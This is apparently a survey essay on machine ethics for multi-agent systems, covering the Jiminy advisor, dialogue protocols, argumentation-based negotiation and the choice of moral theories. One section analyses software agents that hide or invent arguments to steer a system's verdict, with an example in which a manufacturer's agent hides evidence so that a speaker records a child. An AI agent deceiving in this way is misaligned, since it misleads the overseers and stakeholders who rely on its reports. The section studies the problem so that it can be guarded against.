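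In the harder cases, the advisor looks for moral dilemmas, which are incompatible obligations among the sets of arguments it could accept. Liao and colleagues distinguish these from normative conflicts, in which stakeholders disagree about classification, such as whether a conversation counts as blasphemy. The advisor does not try to settle that question for its own sake, but it may have to if one classification leads to an obligation to call the police.

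### Four levels

The advisor looks for dilemmas at four levels and can move to the next if it finds one.

1. *Separate frameworks.* Each avatar builds arguments from its own norms, and the advisor works out which of them that avatar can accept. It then compares the results across avatars.
2. *Pooled arguments.* The advisor puts all these arguments into one graph and adds the attacks between arguments from different avatars.
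3. *Pooled norms.* The advisor combines the norms themselves, so one argument can now use norms from several stakeholders.
4. *Ranked stakeholders.* The advisor applies extra rules of its own that put one stakeholder above another in particular circumstances.

Level two adds attacks, level three adds arguments, and level four changes which attacks succeed. If a level has no dilemma, the advisor can recommend every obligation that appears in at least one of that level's accepted sets.

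### The smart speaker

The main example is a smart speaker that records conversations and comes across evidence of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders are the law, the household and the manufacturer. The example assumes that the manufacturer made the speaker, the speaker collects user data, the data reveal a threat, and the manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders supply six norms, which yield the following arguments.

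| Argument | Content | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the speaker, so it should comply with the law | Law |
| Privacy | The speaker collects user data, so it should protect users' privacy | Household |
| Report | The data reveal a threat, so the speaker should report it | Household |
| Collect | The data reveal a threat, so the speaker should collect data without users' explicit permission | Manufacturer |
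| Business | The manufacturer is registered in Norway, which counts as doing business there | Manufacturer |
| GDPR | The manufacturer does business in Norway, so it should comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law | Manufacturer and law |

Liao and colleagues also specify which conclusions conflict. Law and Privacy attack each other, as do Privacy and Collect, and Collect and GDPR. Collect also attacks Law, and Privacy attacks Report, but only in that direction. Using preferred extensions, the largest sets of arguments that defend all their members, the advisor gets these results, which leave out the arguments that merely state the four facts.

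| Level | Accepted sets | Pairs of obligations in a dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate frameworks | Law's avatar: {Law}; household's: {Privacy}; manufacturer's: {Collect, Business} | 3 |
| 2. Pooled arguments | {Collect, Report, Business} or {Privacy, Business} | 2 |
| 3. Pooled norms | {Law, Report, GDPR, Business}, {Collect, Report, Business} or {Privacy, GDPR, Business} | 5 |
| 4. Ranked stakeholders | {Law, Report, GDPR, Business}, plus the arguments for the ranking | 0 |

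At level one, the household's two norms already conflict. Privacy attacks Report and Report does not attack back, so the household's avatar accepts only Privacy. Each of the three avatars then has one obligation, and no two of these obligations are compatible.

Pooling the arguments reduces the number of dilemmas to two without any stakeholder compromising. Collect attacks Law, and the only argument that could defend Law by attacking Collect is Privacy, which conflicts with Law. No set can both contain Law and defend it, so compliance with the law disappears from both accepted sets, along with the dilemmas that involved it. Report returns in one of the sets because Collect defeats Privacy, the only argument that attacks Report. This creates a new dilemma between reporting the threat and protecting privacy.

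At level three, the advisor can build the GDPR argument, which no stakeholder could have built alone. The manufacturer supplies the premise that registration counts as doing business, and the law supplies the norm for businesses. GDPR attacks Collect and so defends Law, which can be accepted again. Law's two earlier dilemmas return, the two from level two remain, and a fifth appears between GDPR and Collect. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the norms makes the situation worse here, because it adds dilemmas and resolves none. Pooling also works against the manufacturer, whose own statement about registration is now part of an objection to its demand.

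### One changed norm

In an alternative example, Liao and colleagues replace the norm about the GDPR with a permission for a manufacturer doing business in Norway to leave users' privacy unprotected, and pooling the norms resolves the conflict. Levels one and two stay the same, because the law's avatar can't use this permission without the manufacturer's statement about registration. At level three, the two norms combine into an argument that outranks every obligation, defeats Privacy and Collect, and is itself undefeated. The only accepted set contains Law, Report, Business and the new permission, so the advisor recommends complying with the law and reporting the threat.

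It makes sense that a permission not to protect privacy defeats Privacy, but less clear why it should also defeat Collect, since collecting data without consent is a way of not protecting privacy. If we remove that second defeat and recalculate, there is still only one accepted set, but it contains Collect instead of Law. The speaker would then report the threat and keep collecting data without permission. The dilemmas disappear with or without that defeat, so their absence is weak evidence that the advice is good.

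### Ranking the stakeholders

In the original example, the advisor has to go on to level four. Its own rules there are:

- if the device collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer;
- if there is a threat, the law takes priority over the household;
- if there is no threat, the household takes priority over the law.

An attack by a lower-ranked argument now fails, and the higher-ranked argument defeats its attacker instead. Law therefore defeats Collect, which had attacked it, and also defeats Privacy, which cannot attack it in return. GDPR outranks Collect because it has the law's support as well as the manufacturer's. With Privacy and Collect defeated, Report has lost its only attacker, and nothing defeats Law or GDPR. The advisor recommends that the speaker comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat.

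The ranking is itself the conclusion of arguments, so the advisor must avoid circular reasoning, in which a set of arguments creates the priorities that justify it. The advisor adapts a two-stage method that the logician Gerhard Brewka proposed in 1994. It first forms candidate sets that include the ranking arguments. It then applies each candidate's ranking to the graph and keeps the candidate only if it is still an extension. All three sets from level three lead to the same ranking, and the advisor keeps only the one that includes Law.

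A ranking can also produce an answer that was not among the earlier candidates. If we delete the GDPR norm, level three has the same two accepted sets as level two, and neither contains Law. After the ranking, the accepted set is Law, Report and Business. Brewka's original method required the answer to be an extension both before and after the ranking, so it would have given no answer here. Liao and colleagues dropped that requirement.

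There are two reasons to be cautious about the recommended set. First, the household's avatar had preferred privacy to reporting, but the final advice uses the household's norm on reporting and overrules the one on privacy. Second, the advisor treats reporting the recorded information as compatible with the GDPR only because the list of conflicts does not include that pair. A lawyer might well dispute this, but the advisor has no information about what the GDPR requires.

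The same rules give stranger advice on a day without a threat. The speaker has no grounds for Report or Collect, and the household takes priority over the law. Privacy therefore defeats Law, and the advisor recommends protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR while setting aside the general obligation to comply with the law. This is probably a side effect of using one broad label, "comply with the law", for a more specific conflict.

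Some dilemmas may remain after all four levels. Liao and colleagues prove that the obligations within one accepted set never contradict each other or any accepted permission, but they do not prove that the advisor will end up with compatible sets. They leave the conditions under which each level resolves all dilemmas to future work. If a dilemma remains, the advisor could leave the agent free to choose any action, or recommend obligations from as many of the sets as it can combine without a dilemma.

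### How the choice of extension affects the advice

The smart-speaker results depend on using preferred extensions. The grounded extension, which is built from unattacked arguments, is easier to compute, but Liao and colleagues warn that it often leads to empty recommendations.

In the speaker example, every argument for an obligation is under attack at level two, and no unattacked argument defends any of them. The grounded extension therefore contains the facts and Business but no obligations. A single set without obligations cannot contain a dilemma, so by the paper's definitions level two has resolved everything, and the advisor recommends nothing. If the advisor continued to level four, the grounded rule would give the same full advice as the preferred rule. In the alternative example, continuing to level three would be enough. An advisor that uses the grounded rule and stops at the first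 level without a dilemma therefore stops too early in both cases.

Stable extensions defeat every argument they leave out, so they justify advice more firmly than preferred extensions do, but they may not exist. In the smart speaker example, the stable and preferred extensions are the same. If three obligations each attacked the next in a ring, there would be no stable extension, and the only preferred extension would contain none of the three. The advisor would then have no obligation to recommend with either type of extension, unless a ranking of stakeholders broke the ring.

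The advisor may also run short of time, because each level adds arguments or defeats and the number of candidate sets can grow exponentially. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues suggest starting at level one and improving the advice at higher levels until a deadline. This would work poorly in the smart speaker example, where the number of dilemmas goes from three to two to five before it reaches zero. An advisor that ran out of time at level three would face more dilemmas than it did at level one. For sensitive applications, they suggest stopping at the first level without a dilemma, so that the advisor ranks stakeholders only when necessary.

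### Explanations from the graph

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened and not another. The advisor can answer such questions by tracing the arrows that lead to each argument. A householder might ask why the speaker reported the threat instead of protecting the family's privacy. The advisor would answer as follows.

- The obligation to report follows from the household's own norm about grave dangers, together with the fact that the data revealed one.
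- Only Privacy attacks that argument, and the advisor rejected Privacy because Law defeats it.
- Law is secure against Privacy because the law takes priority over the household when there is a threat. It is secure against Collect because the law takes priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data.

Such an explanation is faithful because it retraces the calculation that produced the advice. Liao and colleagues contrast it with a formal proof that a system will behave correctly, which may satisfy a regulator but explains little to most people. They do not test whether people understand the explanations or find them convincing. The householder in this case would learn from the graph that the law took priority, but not why it should.

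### Must stakeholders foresee every situation?

The advisor can only use norms that somebody has already written. Liao and colleagues accept that this limits it to situations the stakeholders have predicted. They reply that people also sometimes discover only afterwards that they acted wrongly, and that legislators amend the law when new dangers appear. Engineers could update an avatar in the same way.

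In a short version of the paper, also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao and colleagues argue against settling the dilemmas before the device goes on sale and building in the answers, even if the stakeholders can predict the situations, because stakeholders can change during a device's lifetime. With separate avatars, engineers can add or remove one without redoing the rest, and can see which stakeholder supported which decision.

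That is a good reason to keep the avatars separate, but it does not help the first time an unforeseen situation arises. A person in such a situation may at least notice that something is wrong. If the situation matches none of the advisor's norms, the advisor classifies it as not morally sensitive and the agent continues its ordinary program, so the gap could go unnoticed until someone complains.

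Writing the norms is also a lot of work. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), supervised by van der Torre, lists the number of hand-written rules and the amount of computation they require among the design's main drawbacks. Alcaraz also objects that the advisor chooses permitted actions in advance and never evaluates what happened afterwards, which can make its advice short-sighted when an action's results are uncertain. The thesis adapts the advisor to supervise an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions.

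### Does ranking stakeholders just move the dispute?

The 2019 version needed a ranking of values, and the 2023 version needs a ranking of stakeholders whenever the first three levels fail. Arguably, this only moves the disagreement from values to stakeholders. In the smart speaker example, reversing a single rule changes the advice. If the household took priority over the law when there was a threat, Privacy would defeat both Law and Report, and the speaker would protect the family's privacy by keeping quiet about the danger.

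Liao and colleagues partly answer this by having the advisor rank stakeholders only as a last resort, and separately for different circumstances. People who could never agree that the law always outranks the family might still agree that it should when lives are at risk. Countries already use rules of this kind to decide whose law governs a cross-border inheritance or contract. But Liao and colleagues note that each country has its own version, while the advisor has only one set.

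The advisor also guards against stakeholders raising their own priority. Suppose the law takes priority in life-threatening situations. The law's avatar classifies the present situation as life-threatening, but another avatar has an argument that defeats this classification. If the advisor applied the ranking too early, the law's avatar could use the priority it gained from its classification to defeat the objection to that classification. The advisor therefore applies a ranking only once the arguments behind it are acceptable. If the two classifications attack each other, however, each can survive in a different extension, and the dilemma may remain.

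Liao and colleagues leave open who should write the ranking rules. They assume that the rules are given and that their source depends on the application. Whoever writes the rules decides the cases that the stakeholders could not resolve. The design does narrow the disagreement, since the stakeholders would only have to agree on who prevails in certain circumstances. But Liao and colleagues wrote all three rules in their example themselves, so it provides no evidence that actual families, companies and governments could agree on such rules.

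### From advisor to dialogue: DJ4ME

The level-three results showed how the advisor can use a stakeholder's own norms against that stakeholder. In *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, Pardo, van der Torre and Yu treat this as a weakness of the design because stakeholders cannot control how the advisor uses their norms to reach a recommendation. A manufacturer that knew the consequences might have preferred not to mention its registration in Norway.

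The problem also gives stakeholders a reason to put as little as possible into their avatars if they must make everything public and know that others could use it against them. Alcaraz points out that a manufacturer's norms might reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with business partners. Liao and colleagues also warned in 2019 that a user who wrote norms after seeing everyone else's might have an unfair advantage.

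Pardo and colleagues propose a Dialogue Jiminy, in which the avatars choose their own arguments and try to persuade each other under a dialogue protocol. An avatar could hold back a damaging premise, or concede a minor point to win a more important one. This would give stakeholders more control, but it would lose an advantage of the original design, in which the advisor pools all the norms and considers every argument that can be built from them. The outcome of a dialogue could also depend on which avatar argues more skilfully, and an avatar might withhold a fact that the others needed.

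The DJ4ME project, short for "A DJ for Machine Ethics", is to build this dialogue system. According to the University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, it has public research funding for 2025 to 2028. The project also plans a language interface that would translate stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules and explain the results of a debate in plain language. The work plan in DJ4ME's *Organization* includes demonstrators of both the original advisor and the dialogue version, with case studies on autonomous cars and food recommendation.

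These case studies would extend the approach beyond the smart speaker's six norms, and the language interface could reduce the work of writing rules by hand. But in April 2026, DJ4ME's *Publications* page listed only the 2023 paper on the original advisor and no results from the project itself.

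## Rules for exchanging arguments and reaching agreement

The avatars in a Dialogue Jiminy would need a dialogue protocol. Most protocols treat the exchange as a game in which the agents take turns making moves. The names of the moves vary, but the main ones are as follows.

- *Propose*: suggest an action, perhaps with something in return.
- *Accept* or *reject*: answer a proposal.
- *Challenge*: ask for the reason behind a statement or a rejection.
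- *Justify*: give that reason.
- *Concede*: agree to something another agent has stated.
- *Withdraw*: take back one's own earlier statement.

Each agent has a commitment store, a public record of the claims it has stated or conceded and not withdrawn. An agent may privately doubt a claim in its store, but the other agents can use the record to hold it to what it said and point out contradictions.

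A protocol controls turn-taking by listing the legal replies to each move. In *Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009), an agent can reject only a proposal that is already on record. The proposer can then make a different proposal, challenge the rejection or close the dialogue. If it runs out of offers, it closes the dialogue and the two agents agree to disagree. Without rules for ending a dialogue, an agent that benefits from delay could keep asking "why?" indefinitely.

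### An ambulance at the park gate

Suppose a software agent controls a gate that replaces the bollards at the entrance to Bench-Capon and Modgil's park, and an ambulance's agent wants to get in. The two agents take turns and may make more than one move per turn.

| Turn | Move | Change to the commitment stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ambulance's agent proposes opening the gate | Ambulance adds "the gate should open" |
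| 2 | The gate's agent rejects the proposal | Gate adds "the gate should stay shut" |
| 3 | The ambulance's agent challenges the rejection | None |
| 4 | The gate's agent justifies it by citing the norm against vehicles, which protects visitors | Gate adds the norm and its purpose |
| 5 | The ambulance's agent concedes both points, then argues that a visitor is having a heart attack and will die without treatment | Ambulance adds the norm, its purpose and the emergency |
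| 6 | The gate's agent challenges the claim about the heart attack | None |
| 7 | The ambulance's agent justifies it by citing an emergency call from inside the park | Ambulance adds the call |
| 8 | The gate's agent concedes the emergency and withdraws its rejection | Gate adds the emergency and removes "the gate should stay shut" |
| 9 | The ambulance's agent proposes that the gate open and the ambulance drive at walking pace | Ambulance adds the new proposal |
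| 10 | The gate's agent accepts, and the dialogue closes | Gate adds the new proposal |

Both agents are still committed to the norm at the end. They have agreed only that its purpose favours an exception today, and the walking pace limits the risk to other visitors. The protocol did not force this result, because it also allowed the gate's agent to close the dialogue at turn 8 without conceding anything. A protocol defines which moves are legal, so each agent also needs a strategy for choosing among them.

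### Persuasion and deliberation in software

Dialogues with different aims can use the same moves. For *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon wrote a program that runs one dialogue of each type side by side and displays the commitment stores after every move. Three agents, Jane, Harry and George, are choosing a restaurant. The persuasion dialogue ends when all three are committed to the view that the persuader's restaurant is acceptable. In the deliberation dialogue, the agents build a shared rule about what makes a restaurant acceptable. This dialogue ends when they agree on a restaurant and can show from the rule and their public commitments that it is acceptable.

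The restaurant choice was the only scenario in the 2019 tests. Kirchev and colleagues scripted the sequence of moves in advance, so the agents did not choose what to say, but users could change the names, cuisines and preferred drink. The program passed all 125 of its unit tests, which are small automatic checks, for example that an illegal move causes an error or that a legal one updates the right store. These results are evidence that the program follows its specification, but they do not show that the dialogues help anyone reach a better decision.

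Writing the program exposed a fault in the specification, which Atkinson, Bench-Capon and the philosopher Douglas Walton published in 2013. The specification let agents make claims only about options they found acceptable, so no agent could object to a bad restaurant. Kirchev and colleagues added a "counterclaim" move to fix this. In an ethical dispute, the same fault would have prevented an agent from objecting to a harmful action.

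### Arguing about rights and obligations

Karunatillake and colleagues' framework uses argumentation-based negotiation, in which agents exchange reasons as well as offers. It starts from social commitments, which are duties that the holder of one role has to the holder of another. For example, a doctoral student has a duty to give the supervisor a thesis, and the supervisor has a right to demand it, to ask why it is late and, in some cases, to claim compensation. An agent may be unable to meet all its commitments, so each has a strength between 0 and 1.

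This structure gives agents a list of points to argue about. An agent that refuses a request may have the wrong information about who holds which role, what the role requires or how strong the obligation is. The requesting agent can dispute one of these premises, supply a missing one or point out that two obligations conflict. It can also use the obligations to bargain, for instance by promising to meet one if the refusing agent meets another, or by threatening to end the relationship.

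In the paper's 18-move example, a supervisor, Ben, wants his student, Andy, to write a journal paper, but Andy has time for only one paper and has chosen to write one for a conference. Ben says that Andy has an obligation to his supervisor to write the journal paper. Andy replies that he has the same kind of obligation to write the conference paper, then adds that this obligation is stronger. Ben tells Andy he has misunderstood, reminds him who his supervisor is and says that the journal paper matters more, and Andy concedes.

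Ben can settle the question because both obligations are to him. If Andy had instead promised the time to his project manager, Ben's view of which duty was stronger would carry less weight. The project manager could not object, because the protocol covers only two agents at a time.

### When arguing paid off

Karunatillake and colleagues tested the framework in a simulated economy of 30 agents. Each agent had 20 to 30 tasks, worth £1,000 on average, and varying levels of three skills. Agents could hire each other, but each could work on only one task at a time. An agent could cancel a job to take a better one if it paid back the agreed price plus 10%.

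The agents also had roles that obliged them to provide skills to one another or pay a penalty. The experimenters varied how much of the information about who held which role they hid, from none to all. If an agent did not know that another was entitled to a penalty of 100, it paid nothing, and the other agent, expecting 100, noticed the difference. Under the baseline strategy, the agent entitled to the penalty accepted whatever compensation it received. Under the arguing strategies, the two agents compared their reasons and corrected their information about the roles.

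Karunatillake and colleagues measured the total earnings of all the agents and the number of messages they sent, averaged over 30 runs.

| Strategy | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argue if the compensation seems too low | Claim compensation without arguing | Higher earnings when information was incomplete; 12% fewer messages when half was missing |
| Also ask for reasons after the last rejection | Argue only about compensation | Similar earnings, fewer messages |
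| Also ask for reasons after the first rejection | Ask after the last rejection | Similar earnings, fewer messages still |
| Trade away a right that is of no use in the current time slot | Ask after the first rejection | 69.4% of tasks completed instead of 61.5%; 10.1% fewer messages |
| Trade away a right from a less important later task | Ask after the first rejection | 71.9% of tasks completed instead of 61.5%; 13.8% fewer messages |

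Arguing reduced the number of messages because agents could apply what they learned in one negotiation to later ones. In one setting, agents that argued began with 60% of the information about roles and had about 90% by the end, while agents that did not argue stayed at 60%. With half the information missing, arguing cut the average number of messages from 335,424 to 294,322. Asking for reasons early helped because an agent that learned why it had been turned down could stop asking an agent that lacked the skill, or immediately offer a price the other agent would accept.

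Arguing made no difference when the agents had all the information, since they had no mistakes to correct, or when they had no information, since an agent that knows of no rights cannot notice a violation. The advantage of arguing also shrank as the experimenters increased the number of roles from 3 to 20, because an agent with many rights could use another one if it did not know about the first. Arguing then gave a significant benefit only when 80–90% of the information was missing.

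The 2009 experiments compared arguing with claiming compensation, but not with avoiding the conflict, for example by finding another partner. The group had compared arguing with avoidance in an earlier study and reports that arguing helped more when resources were scarce.

Two features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to ethics. First, the agents never lied, and they could use a built-in check to find out whether a disputed premise was true. When the researchers weakened this check so that 80% of the arguments ended without a clear result, arguing still earned more than the baseline. But a failed check left the question open, while a real dispute can end with the wrong answer. Second, an agent could break any obligation by paying a penalty and then owed nothing further, so the experiment contains no action that would remain wrong after payment. Karunatillake and colleagues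 mention a soldier with a duty to kill and a moral obligation not to, but leave such conflicts to future work.

### Choosing the norms themselves

The agents in that economy argued about which obligations they had, but not about the rules behind those obligations. In *Dialogues on moral theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018), agents propose new rules for their society. A moral theory here is a set of rules with priorities among them. The dialogue starts from the present theory. In each round, agents propose theories and a fixed choice rule selects one. The dialogue ends when nobody makes a proposal.

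The system can value a theory by building arguments from the theory's rules, finding the grounded extension, and adding up what the rules behind the accepted arguments are worth to each agent. It then applies one of four choice rules.

- *Utility*: choose the theory with the highest total welfare.
- *Maximin*: choose the theory that gives the worst-off agent the most.
- *Pareto efficiency*: choose a theory that no other proposal improves on for one agent without making another worse off.
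- *Impartiality*: draw a theory at random, with equal chances.

Governatori and colleagues give an example with three agents: a person with a high salary, a person whose high income comes from tax evasion, and a person with a low income.

| Theory | Total | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0: the present rules | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| T1: slightly higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, severe punishment for evasion | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
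| T2: the same taxes and subsidies, but shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| T3: an amnesty for tax evasion | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The utility rule selects T1, whose total is 8. Maximin selects T2, where nobody gets less than 2. Governatori and colleagues say that Pareto efficiency selects T3, but T1, T2 and T3 all satisfy their definition, because moving from any of these to another makes someone worse off. Of the three, only T3 leaves nobody worse off than under T0. Judging options against T0 protects whatever people have now, and here it favours an amnesty that benefits the tax evader and gives the low earner nothing.

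The Pareto rule can also leave the agents with a worse theory than one they proposed earlier. Governatori and colleagues state that if the current theory is always among the proposals, the final theory will be the best of all those proposed, by whichever of the first three standards the dialogue uses. This is true of utility and maximin, which rank every theory on a single scale, but their own payoffs give a counterexample for Pareto efficiency. Suppose the agents propose all four theories and the rule selects T1. In the next round, they propose only T1 and T0. The low earner prefers T1 and the other two prefer T0, so both are Pareto efficient and the rule may select T0. If the dialogue stops there, the agents end up with T0, although they had earlier proposed T3, which is better for the tax evader and no worse for anyone else.

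The random draw is meant to echo the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. But the draw ignores the payoffs. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people would expect about 2.7 from T1, 2 from T2 and 2.3 from T3. They would choose T1 if they cared about the average, or T2 if they cared only about the worst case, but they would have no reason to give T3 the same chance as the others. The draw is also impartial between proposals rather than people, so an agent that submitted five versions of its favourite theory would have five chances of winning.

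Despite the paper's title, the agents never challenge one another or justify anything to each other. The system uses arguments to assign values to the theories, and the choice rule then determines the outcome. Agents that disagree about whether to use utility or maximin would need a further procedure, just as agents with different value orderings did.

### Agreement through bargaining

In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier object to designers choosing the ethical standard in advance. They point out that robots with different roles may work together in a home for the elderly, and that cars from different companies share the road. Even if each machine follows an acceptable standard, the combined result may be unacceptable. They propose that agents develop a shared code of conduct through repeated interaction, as they think human societies did.

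The agents would play a series of games, such as 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Agents would recognise each other from one game to the next and simulate the consequences of their actions. They could also propose rules of behaviour, which others could accept or reject. A rule that lasted through repeated games would become part of the code. Nallur and Collier draw on a game theory result that cooperation can be stable if players expect to meet again and can easily monitor each other.

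Their paper describes work in progress and reports no results. It also assumes that agents will keep to a code they have accepted, which an experiment would need to test. A more basic objection is that a rule can last because it suits the agents that bargained over it. Two care robots could settle on a stable division of work that leaves a resident waiting for help, though she had no part in the bargaining. Governatori and colleagues' maximin rule would at least count her payoff if the designers included her among the agents.

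### Adjudicating between conflicting reports

Agents sometimes have no time to reach agreement. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes an adjudicator, an agent that collects conflicting reports and recommends a decision. The reporting agents do not have to persuade each other or accept the result.

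The adjudicator gives a belief one of four strengths.

1. At least one other agent believes it.
2. Believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgment.
3. Believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
4. Every agent believes it.

Other things being equal, one position is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it.

In the paper's one scenario, a military squad suspects that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack. The squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building. That depends on whether the expected benefits outweigh the harm, which depends on who is inside. The squad receives four reports, one after another.

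| Report | Do the benefits outweigh the harm? | Strength of the adjudicator's belief that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody | No | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside | No view | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Yes | 1 |
| The low-altitude drone, after a repair, sees two civilians and a car engine | No | 3 |

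The repaired drone's report replaces its earlier one, leaving two "no" answers and one "yes". The adjudicator concludes that destroying the building would not be justified.

That seems the right decision, but the two drones answer "no" for incompatible reasons. The high-altitude drone reports that the building is empty, while the other reports that it contains civilians. If the adjudicator first asked whether anyone was inside, the radar and the repaired drone would outvote the high-altitude drone by two to one. Discarding the high-altitude drone's answer would then leave one "yes" and one "no" on the question that matters. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the adjudicator as weighing the reasoning behind each report, but the four strengths they define depend on how many agents hold each view. They have implemented only part of the reasoning for this scenario and assume other software has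 already turned the sensor data into logical statements.

### Hiding and inventing arguments

The adjudicator allows for faulty agents, but not for agents that choose their reports to get the verdict they want. Such an agent might hide a true argument or invent a false one. Rahwan and Larson (2008) study this problem in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*. They use mechanism design, the branch of game theory concerned with designing rules under which self-interested agents produce a good outcome.

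In their model, each agent privately holds some arguments and chooses which to reveal. All agents reveal their arguments at the same time, and the system accepts those in the grounded extension. Agents can hide arguments but cannot invent them, and each wants as many of its own accepted as possible. The system is *strategy-proof* if revealing everything is a dominant strategy for every agent, meaning that no other choice would get more of its arguments accepted, whatever the others do.

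An agent's best strategy is to reveal all its arguments if none of them defeats another of its own, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of defeats. Chains with an even number are harmless because the first argument helps defend the last.

An agent that does not meet this condition may gain by hiding something. Suppose a smart speaker's manufacturer wants to record conversations, and the stakeholders' agents hold five arguments.

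| Argument | Holder | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| C: recordings would improve speech recognition, so the speaker should make them | Manufacturer | None |
| E: recordings would help to find faults, so the speaker should make them | Manufacturer | None |
| D: the speaker is in a child's bedroom, so it should not record | Household | C and E |
| B: the room is registered as an office | Law | D |
| A: the device log shows that the registration is out of date | Manufacturer | B |

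If the manufacturer reveals everything, A defeats B, so D is accepted and defeats both C and E. The grounded extension is {A, D}, which contains one of the manufacturer's arguments. If it hides the log, nothing defeats B, so D is rejected and the grounded extension is {B, C, E}, which contains two of the manufacturer's arguments. The manufacturer does better by hiding the log, and the speaker records a child. The guarantee does not cover this case because the chain from A to C has three defeats.

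The condition is easiest to meet when an agent's arguments all support the same conclusion. But agents in ethical disputes often have mixed evidence, which is likely to include a fact that counts against their own case. They may also have a legitimate reason to stay silent, since an argument can reveal private information.

Karunatillake and colleagues tested what happened when agents in their simulated economy withheld information about roles if revealing it would lose them more through obligations than it would gain them through rights. Total earnings fell slightly and the number of messages rose, with larger differences when 70–90% of the information was missing. However, all the agents used the same strategy and the researchers reported only group totals, so the experiment shows that withholding harmed the society, but not whether a single agent that withheld information among honest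 ones would have gained. If it would, each agent has a reason to withhold information even though this leaves the group worse off.

Later research relaxed some assumptions of the 2008 model. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé) considers agents that care whether one focal argument is accepted, not how many are, which is more realistic for an agent that wants a particular decision. It also gives the first analysis of agents that can lie. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* (Pan, Larson and Rahwan) studies truthful disclosure when the system uses preferred extensions, of which there may be several.

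Agents can still have an incentive to invent arguments under the condition that removes their incentive to hide them. Suppose the manufacturer held only C and E, neither of which defeats the other. It would gain nothing by hiding either, but it could invent the claim that no child lives in the house. If nobody else had an argument against that claim, the claim would defeat D and the system would accept C and E. The system needs a way to check such claims against evidence. At the park, an invented emergency call would open the gate as easily as a real one unless the gate's agent could verify calls with the emergency service.

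## What explicit ethical principles add

The park gate's agent can't tell from one verified emergency call how the ambulance's agent will behave at their next meeting, or whether it would be safe to give that agent the gate code. To judge this, it needs to know how the other agent chooses its actions. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) proposes that agents represent their ethics explicitly, in separate parts that they can examine and exchange. An agent can then use the same procedure to choose its own actions and to judge those of others.

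### From beliefs to a judged action

Cointe and colleagues divide an agent's ethics into a theory of the good, which classifies actions as good or bad, and a theory of the right, which determines what the agent should do given what it wants and what is possible. The two can conflict. Stealing is bad, for example, but some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may rightly steal an apple from a supermarket.

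The theory of the good contains value supports and moral rules. A value support links an action in a given situation to a value. For example, giving to a poor agent promotes generosity. A moral rule labels an action or value as moral or immoral in a given situation. The theory of the right consists of ethical principles and a preference order over them. Each principle is a test that an action passes or fails, depending on whether the agent can do it, wants to do it and considers it moral.

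The procedure has five steps.

1. The agent observes the world and updates its beliefs and desires.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It uses its value supports and moral rules to label actions as moral or immoral.
4. It tests each action against each principle.
5. It selects the actions that pass the highest-ranked principle that any action passes. Lower-ranked principles can break ties.

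Cointe and colleagues tried this on a small program about Robin Hood, who wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. He believes Paul is the only poor agent, and his moral rule is that generosity to the poor is moral. He has six ranked principles, and the top three are enough to settle the case.

| Action | 1. Moral and desired | 2. Moral and not undesired | 3. Desired and not immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
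| Give to Paul | No | Yes | No |
| Steal from Prince John | No | No | Yes |
| Court Marian | No | No | Yes |

No action satisfies the first principle, so Robin follows the second and gives to Paul. If he ranked the third principle above the second, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter (another rich man) and courting Marian would be equally right. So the order of principles matters here as much as the order of values did for Hal and Carla.

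The tests can also give doubtful results. In another of the paper's examples, a killer asks a householder where his victim is hiding and threatens to kill the householder too. The householder can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Refusing passes all three of the householder's principles, so with tie-breaking it wins however the principles are ordered. But telling the truth passes the top-ranked principle, the doctrine of double effect, so without tie-breaking the procedure would treat betraying the victim as no worse than refusing. This doctrine permits an unintended bad effect if there is a serious enough reason for it. Many people would deny that telling the truth passes this test, and reordering the principles would not correct that result.

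### Judging another agent

Suppose Little John gives money to Peter. Robin can judge this in three ways, depending on how much he knows.

- *Blind judgment.* Robin uses only his own beliefs and ethics. He would have given to Paul, so he judges the gift unethical.
- *Partially informed judgment.* Robin replaces some of his own information with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and given those beliefs Robin judges the gift ethical.
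- *Fully informed judgment.* Robin uses all of Little John's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, and so reproduces his whole calculation.

Robin could also use only Little John's theory of the good, as a patient might judge a doctor by the medical code, or only his theory of the right. Comparing the results shows where the two outlaws disagree, which in this case is about who is poor. A fully informed judgment tests only whether agents follow their own ethics, so a thief whose principles permit theft would pass.

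In this system, "unethical" is a broad label for any action the judge would not have selected. *Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of the story in which courting Marian is unethical if Robin could give to a poor peasant instead, but ethical otherwise.

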